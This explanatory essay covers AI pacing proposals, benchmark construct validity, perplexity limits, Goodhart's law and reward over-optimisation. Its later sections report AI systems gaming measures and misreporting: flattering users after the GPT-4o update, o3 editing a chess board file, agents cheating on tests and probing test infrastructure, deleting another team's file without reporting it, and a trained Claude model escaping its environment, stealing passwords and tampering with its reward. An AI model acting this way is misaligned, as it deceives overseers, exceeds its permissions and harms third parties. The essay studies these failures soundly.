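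The plan largely avoids this by covering only companies at or near the frontier. But VandeHei and Allen observe that small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous. Whoever drafts the law will have to choose between burdening small developers and leaving some of their models untested.

Sacks also argued in September that the companies could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough alone. He has the better argument for the worst risks, because liability pays out after the harm, and no company can compensate for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The race models also predict that voluntary slowing is hardest when rivals are close.

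The worry about China concerns the size of the American lead. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is therefore between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival. If the gap shrinks, the 2016 model predicts that the leader will later feel less able to take safety precautions. Customers can add to this pressure, as the US Department of War does by stating a preference for speed.

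Amodei would pair slower development with tighter export controls on China, so that the US lead shrinks less, and with efforts to coordinate with the Chinese government. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a six-week delay, but by Amodei's figures a one-year delay would use up the whole lead unless the controls also slowed China or China agreed to slow down.

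Slower progress also delays benefits, and Amodei doesn't dismiss this cost. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. One way to weigh the loss is to compare it with what a catastrophe would destroy. If a catastrophe would cost the world 50 years of AI's benefits, a six-week delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

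6 / (50 × 52) ≈ 0.23 percentage points

Someone who gives more weight to patients alive today, or who thinks a catastrophe would be less harmful, would require a larger reduction. Testing cannot determine how much weight those patients should get.

### Delay without better tests

These comparisons all assume that a delay reduces risk. Waiting alone does not, and even 30,000 runs of a test will not reveal a failure that the test can't trigger. Similarly, Amodei says he opposed a slowdown in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study, as models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive people in significant ways. He calls current models a gold mine for alignment research, and believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

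The institutions that would use the time are less ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposals for regulation and found that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies mostly still had to be built. Amodei's plan would need these too. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the plan would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, so someone would have to measure both capability and safety.

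Developers can build some of these tests during a delay, and the staff whom Anthropic moved could work on them. But a regulator would also need an agreed measure of capability, such as how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI has suggested. A company that knows the measure can train its models to stay just below the limit.

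## Why performance targets are not neutral

A regulator that limits capability and a company that won't release a model until it passes a safety test both need to turn a goal into a number. A performance target consists of a measure and the score a system must reach on it. The measure is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the goal. The people who write the test have to choose what to measure and how, and the best choice depends on who will use the system and where. The result still looks neutral because a computer can apply the finished test to every model in the same way.

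### From a goal to a score

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to set a performance target for an assistant that answers patients' medical questions. The hospitals must first choose among several reasonable goals. Managers may want fewer needless visits to the emergency department, while a regulator may care most that the assistant never tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home. An assistant that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital meets the regulator's goal but not the managers'.

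If the group settles on "good medical advice", it still has to define it. One definition that seems easy to check is agreement with official guidelines, but these differ between countries. England's health service invites women for breast screening every three years from about the age of 50, while an expert panel in the United States recommends it every two years from 40. An assistant that tells a healthy woman of 45 that she isn't due for screening yet would follow the English guideline but contradict the American one.

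The next choice is which questions to ask. Questions from medical licensing exams are easy to obtain and come with an answer key, but they also include the relevant facts, which patients often leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing facts, but exam questions wouldn't measure that improvement.

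The mix of questions can also decide which assistant wins. Take two invented assistants:

| Assistant | Routine questions right | Emergencies right | Score if 5% of questions are emergencies | Score if 50% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 98% | 70% | 96.6% | 84% |
| Q | 94% | 90% | 93.8% | 92% |

A test in which 5 percent of the questions involve emergencies might match an ordinary day at the hospital. Raising that share to 50 percent gives more weight to the questions on which a mistake could kill someone. Both choices are defensible, but different systems score best under each.

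The scoring rule can also determine which system wins. Suppose one assistant answers all 100 questions and gets 85 right, while a more cautious one answers 70, gets 67 right, and refers the patient to a doctor on the other 30. If only right answers count, the first wins by 85 to 67. If each wrong answer also loses four points, the cautious assistant wins by 55 to 25. Scores also depend on the answer key. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 percent without cheating.

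### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) borrows terms from the social sciences for this problem. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as poverty, intelligence or the quality of medical advice. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, which requires assumptions about how the two are related. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

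Developers in the United States built software to choose patients for extra care. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but they trained the software to predict health-care costs. Health-care spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers who discovered this estimated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves understated Black patients' medical needs.

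Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for validity. For the medical assistant, they might look like this:

| Kind of validity | What the hospitals would check |
| --- | --- |
| Face | Doctors find the questions and scores plausible |
| Content | The test covers every part of good advice, including asking the patient for missing facts |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other accepted measures, such as doctors' reviews of real conversations |
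| Discriminant | Scores don't mostly reflect something else, such as long answers or fluent English |
| Predictive | Assistants with higher scores later do better on related outcomes, such as fewer missed emergencies |
| Hypothesis | Scores behave as medical knowledge suggests, for instance rising when the assistant can see a patient's records |
| Consequential | Using the scores to choose an assistant has acceptable effects on patients |

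A test can pass some of these checks and fail others. Exam questions look plausible to doctors, but the British experiment suggests they do little to predict how patients fare with an assistant.

Developers of AI benchmarks often provide little of this evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and how they scored the answers. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had a disputed definition or none at all. In 27 percent, the makers used whatever tasks were convenient to obtain. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites the review's finding that only 16 percent of the papers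 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

That omission can produce a ranking that reflects only chance. If one assistant gets 86 percent on a test of 200 medical questions and another gets 83 percent on a separate set of 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 points, so the lower-scoring assistant could easily be the better one. Differences also become small once most models do well. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had become poor at separating the best models. They still regard benchmark scores as useful evidence, and a drop from 86 to 40 percent would be hard to attribute to chance or a disputed definition.

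### Error costs and the pass mark

Even a valid test doesn't determine what score is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science alone can't settle such questions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

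The medical assistant makes the same kind of decision whenever it tells a patient to seek urgent care or to wait. Suppose that two hospitals use the same model, which estimates the probability that a patient has an emergency. Each hospital has 10,000 patients, and the model's estimates are correct on average:

| Estimated probability | Patients | Emergencies among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 7 |
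| 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| 10% | 800 | 80 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

The city hospital sends flagged patients to a crowded emergency department, where each needless visit delays someone else's treatment. It judges a missed emergency to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At the second hospital, a nurse calls flagged patients back within minutes. A false alarm there does so little harm that a missed emergency is 99 times as bad. Under the threshold rule for safeguard filters, the assistant should flag a patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 percent, at the city hospital and above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent, at the second.

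| Threshold | False alarms | Missed emergencies | Total cost to the city hospital | Total cost to the second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 820 | 47 | **1,713** | 5,473 |
| 1% | 2,780 | 7 | 2,913 | **3,473** |

Each harm is measured in units of one false alarm at that hospital. Each hospital's threshold is the best one for its own patients, who would be worse off under the other's. The thresholds differ because false alarms have different consequences for patients at the two hospitals. The hospitals agree on the facts and may also agree on the value of a life.

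A single pass mark for accuracy would hide all this. The assistant classifies 91.3 percent of patients correctly with the 5 percent threshold and 72.1 percent with the 1 percent threshold. A regulator that required 90 percent accuracy would therefore forbid the 1 percent threshold, which is the right one for the second hospital. An assistant that told all 10,000 patients to wait would pass with 97.7 percent accuracy, despite missing all 227 emergencies. Judging an assistant by accuracy means treating a missed emergency as no worse than a false alarm, a value judgement that hardly anybody would defend.

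### Leaving the choice to others

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. The two hospitals work this way. The developers supply the probability and each hospital judges how bad each kind of error would be, so nobody at the AI company has to decide how bad a needless visit is.

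Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent must already have accepted that figure as correct. Jeffrey could answer that reporting an estimate doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Heather Douglas makes the objection harder to answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), because she looks at the choices scientists make before they calculate anything. In her main example, groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide a tumour risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks leaving people exposed to dioxin. The resulting tumour count doesn't show that the pathologist made this judgement.

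The medical assistant's training data also contain borderline cases. Suppose that doctors would keep 80 of the 2,000 patients with an estimated probability of 2 percent overnight as a precaution, then send them home well. If the developers had labelled such cases as emergencies, the estimate for this group would have been 120 out of 2,000, or 6 percent. The city hospital, with its threshold still at 5 percent, would then flag all 2,000.

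Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the pass mark but not for the labels. Reporting probabilities is still good practice, because it lets each hospital decide how bad each kind of error is, whereas a bare "urgent" or "not urgent" imposes the developer's view on everyone. Developers can also publish how they labelled borderline cases, or give estimates under both definitions, so that the hospital can adjust its threshold. But they can't do this for every choice, and deciding which choices are important enough to publish also takes judgement.

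### What an average rating hides

Many targets depend on people's ratings because there is no answer key for whether a response is kind, helpful or offensive. Raters differ in systematic ways. For example, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked politically and demographically diverse Americans to rate how toxic social media posts were. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on such ratings will therefore depend on which raters the developer hires.

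People also disagree about what is helpful. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

Averaging ratings conceals differences between communities. Suppose 80 raters from one community rate a blunt answer about a terminal illness 4.5 out of 5, and 20 from another, where families expect to hear such news before the patient does, rate it 2. Its average of 4.0 beats a gentler answer that everyone rates 3.9. With equal numbers from both communities, the blunt answer would average 3.25 and lose. Whoever recruits the raters therefore partly decides what counts as a good answer, perhaps without meaning to.

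Some disagreement between raters is error. If one rater overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs and another notices it, they should not compromise, and better instructions or more qualified raters will help. But raters who understand a question perfectly may still want different things, such as how bluntly to tell a patient bad news, and better instructions can't settle that. The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) keeps such differences visible. More than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations for safety, and every rating stays linked to the rater's background. A developer can then require a minimum score from each group instead of a high average, though it still has to decide which groups to count.

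### The same models on three tests

The research group Epoch AI compares models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Epoch also tested these two and four other models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard.

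Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an earlier round, averaging 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which summarizes that round, suggests why benchmark scores can diverge from performance at work. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Epoch's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning a research project, require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

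A combined index can also hide differences between the benchmarks that go into it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index for two slightly older models:

| Model | Whole index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170, a record | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

A software company that chose a model by its overall index score would have picked the one that was worse at programming. The index fairly summarizes the benchmarks it contains, but nobody's job consists of those benchmarks in those proportions.

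Epoch's work isn't a neutral standard, and neither is GDPx, a benchmark that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis built from 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, and chose those where they expect frontier models to matter most instead of following each industry's share of the economy. That selection suits an investor tracking the frontier, but it's less useful to hospitals because it includes biology and leaves out patient care.

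Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the lead on Epoch's index, both fall short of the standard for Epoch's own work, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads alone on GDPx. All three results can be correct. Some of the differences on GDPx may be noise, because its 206 tasks are spread over eleven fields, or about 19 per field. If a model passes half the tasks in a field, the standard error of its score there is about 11 points.

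### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A regulator who wants to avoid arguments about which tasks to include might look for a more basic measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that most methods for building modern AI draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should track how well the model predicts that text.

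Perplexity measures this prediction on text that the model didn't see in training. For a text of N tokens, in which the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ before seeing it,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a short text, their product is 0.1 and the perplexity is the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. The model's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1, according to ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity*. The logarithm of perplexity is the average pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports.

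According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, which might be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

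OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity has the advantage of needing no answer key or raters. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) says it has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But perplexity depends on choices about which units and text to use and what to leave out.

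The choice of unit matters because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 910. A model that divides the text into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,820 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.50 and appears far past OpenAI's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

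Comparing the two models also requires testing them on the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own text, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could put together a shared set of texts fairly easily. That party would have to choose which texts to include. A limit measured on source code would constrain progress in programming most directly, while one measured on medical papers would matter more to hospitals.

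A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct predictions. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.55 every time. That token is always its top choice, so the model never errs, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. A second model gives the right token 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the tenth time. It errs on a tenth of the tokens, yet its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.47. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. Perplexity rewards justified confidence as well as correct choices, and whether that is desirable depends on how the model will be used.

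### Anthropic's reply

The biggest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica give his figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal score for overall capability:

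| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have ruled out GPT-4.5 before it ruled out o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from work done after pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. The graph shows pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a limit would constrain OpenAI more now.

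Kaplan also objects that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would track the loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but somebody must pick the tasks for the capability score and define evasion, which are choices that perplexity seemed to avoid. The effect on research is hard to measure even with access to a company's internal data, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's acceleration shows.

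Perplexity still has some use. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on it, though they prefer other proposals. They argue that the limit is incomplete because it doesn't cover later training, but that this doesn't make it harmful. That seems right if the other measures are also adopted. If companies treated the limit as sufficient, they could keep building more capable models while complying with it.

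There is still no pass mark. Pachocki himself lists as a difficulty the weak link between perplexity and tests that people can act on, and Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. A regulator would therefore set the limit without knowing what systems could do on either side of it. This is inductive risk on a very large scale, because the world loses useful systems if the limit is too strict, and people may lose the ability to oversee them if it is too loose. Altman and Brockman don't name a first limit, and they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

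### Benchmarks for objectivity

On 9 January, the US Secretary of War signed a memo, mostly about adopting AI faster, that forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" (Department of War, 2026). The memo gives the department's chief digital and AI office 90 days to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity", which are to be a primary criterion for buying models, but it doesn't define objectivity any further.

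Part of this is measurable. An officer who asks for the range of a missile or the text of a treaty needs a true answer, and evaluators can check the model's answer against a key. A model that got such facts wrong to please one political side would be a bad purchase for any buyer.

Choosing which facts to test is harder. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of questions right when the true answer embarrasses the left and 98 percent when it embarrasses the right, while a second model has the opposite pattern. On a test with 80 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, the first model scores 91.6 percent and the second 96.4 percent. With 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second, the scores are reversed, even though every answer in the key is true in both tests. With 50 of each, the models tie at 94 percent, but someone has to judge which side each question embarrasses, and raters of different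 politics will judge differently, as they did with toxic posts.

Truthfulness can also conflict with balance. If one party makes more false statements than the other on a subject, a truthful model's answers will contradict that party more often. This would count as bias on a test that penalises unequal treatment, but as success on a test of truth. The memo's wording favours truth, but it also says social ideology has no place in the department, and it gives no rule for telling an ideological answer from a true one that somebody dislikes.

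Many questions have no true answer to put in an answer key. Whether a past war was justified, or how many civilian deaths a military target is worth, depends on values as well as facts. A model could decline to answer, list the main positions or take one. Developers train it to do one of these, and whoever writes the training instructions is also tuning the model. If developers removed one ideology's influence, the model would still reflect the standard they used to recognise that influence.

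The department could still usefully test narrower qualities, each under its own name. It could measure accuracy on settled facts, and separately ask the same question with the parties' names swapped to see whether the model applies the same standard to both. A buyer would learn more from good results on these two tests than from a single score for objectivity.

### Findings that survive the choice

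Once the makers of a test have stated their definition, questions, answer key and scoring rule, the score is a matter of fact. Another laboratory can repeat the test and find a mistake, but how many of the 200 medical questions an assistant got right by that key doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

Some comparisons also hold regardless of these choices. If one assistant does better than another on both routine questions and emergencies, it scores higher with every mix of the two. This is dominance again, applied to kinds of question instead of goals. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, but their makers can calculate where the ranking changes. If e is the share of emergencies in the test, P scores 98 − 28e and Q scores 94 − 4e, so P scores higher when e is below one sixth and Q scores higher when it is above. A hospital that knows what share of its own cases are emergencies can use that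 threshold to choose between them.

The same method works for choosing the threshold. Lowering it from 5 to 1 percent finds 40 more emergencies but causes 1,960 more false alarms, or 49 for each additional emergency found. The lower threshold is therefore better for any hospital that considers a missed emergency more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers can establish this ratio and check it against new patients, but the hospital has to decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

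## What happens when a system is optimised for its target

The hospitals in the example used their test only to choose among finished assistants. A developer can also use such a test in training, and any flaw in the test then changes how the assistant behaves. Suppose doctors give longer answers higher ratings because thorough answers tend to be long. An assistant trained on these ratings will at first become more thorough. Once it has nothing useful left to add, it can still raise its score by padding its answers.

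This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training a system on a proxy usually improves its performance on the real goal at first, but later makes it worse.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then optimise a language model for the predicted ratings. Having people rate the results would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They treated the large model's score as the true reward and a small model's score as the proxy.

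The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d (a − b d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how much the chosen answers differ from the model's usual answers, and for best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1) / n. The number a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's flaws reduce that gain.

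With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By d = 10 the whole gain is gone, although the proxy's score has kept rising. The next table applies the formula to different numbers of answers, for this proxy and for a worse one:

| Answers written | d | True reward, b = 0.1 | True reward, b = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
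| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.16 |

With the better proxy, the peak would come at about 200 billion answers, so a developer would run out of computing budget long before reaching it. The worse proxy peaks at about 43 answers, so generating 1,000 gives a worse result than stopping at 43. Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy model grew. The curve they fitted to results for up to 1,000 answers correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

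Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, followed a slightly different curve, d (a − b ln d). It can also move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can, so over-optimisation is a greater practical danger with reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training, where what it learnt about quality no longer holds. A model might also manipulate the measure deliberately, but they thought their GPT-3 models too weak for that and warned against extending the curve to stronger systems. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy and never declines.

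Later work has extended the result to other training methods and to the amount of human feedback. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not cure it and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of feedback. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

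√ min(ln M, K)

Once the divergence K passes about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so the developer can use twice the divergence, but the gain rises only by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. More feedback therefore helps, but each equal increase in gain requires many more comparisons than the last.

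Both experiments with reward models treat the large model's judgement as correct, but real raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, that learnt to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals and gives each a weight. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they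 weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 6 and 10. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 8 + 6w and 5 + 10w, so training favours flattery when w exceeds 0.75.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update mostly looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results, and it released the update because of the results.

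The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had just been trained to increase. It could hardly detect that the responses users liked were no longer good for them.

Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

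OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These steps take time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and a two-week trial for each would have added ten weeks of waiting.

### Reward hacking

A model can win people's approval by flattering them, but when a program checks the result, the model can exploit the program instead. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. Researchers often call this cheating, which does not necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive.

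In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs. In one case it edited the file that stored the board.

Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1 percent. Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under such instructions than without them.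 Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results for ordinary office and programming work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The results range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent:

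| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or to Neon's. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers.

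When agents work in teams, one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat helped only partly, since 34 percent of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. Deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would therefore protect a team better than labelling it, but agents would lose a record of what had already failed.

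### From cheating to worse behaviour

A model that learns to cheat may also learn a more general behaviour that OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which the model bases its actions on what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI compares this to an X-ray classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took the picture instead of the signs of disease. Both appear to work in training but fail when the shortcut stops matching the goal.

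Anthropic tested how far this can go by training a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks known to allow cheating. The model learnt to cheat, and then behaved much worse in simulations of other work. In tests of hacking ability, it broke out of its closed environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and give dangerous biological advice if a grader seemed to want it. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks.

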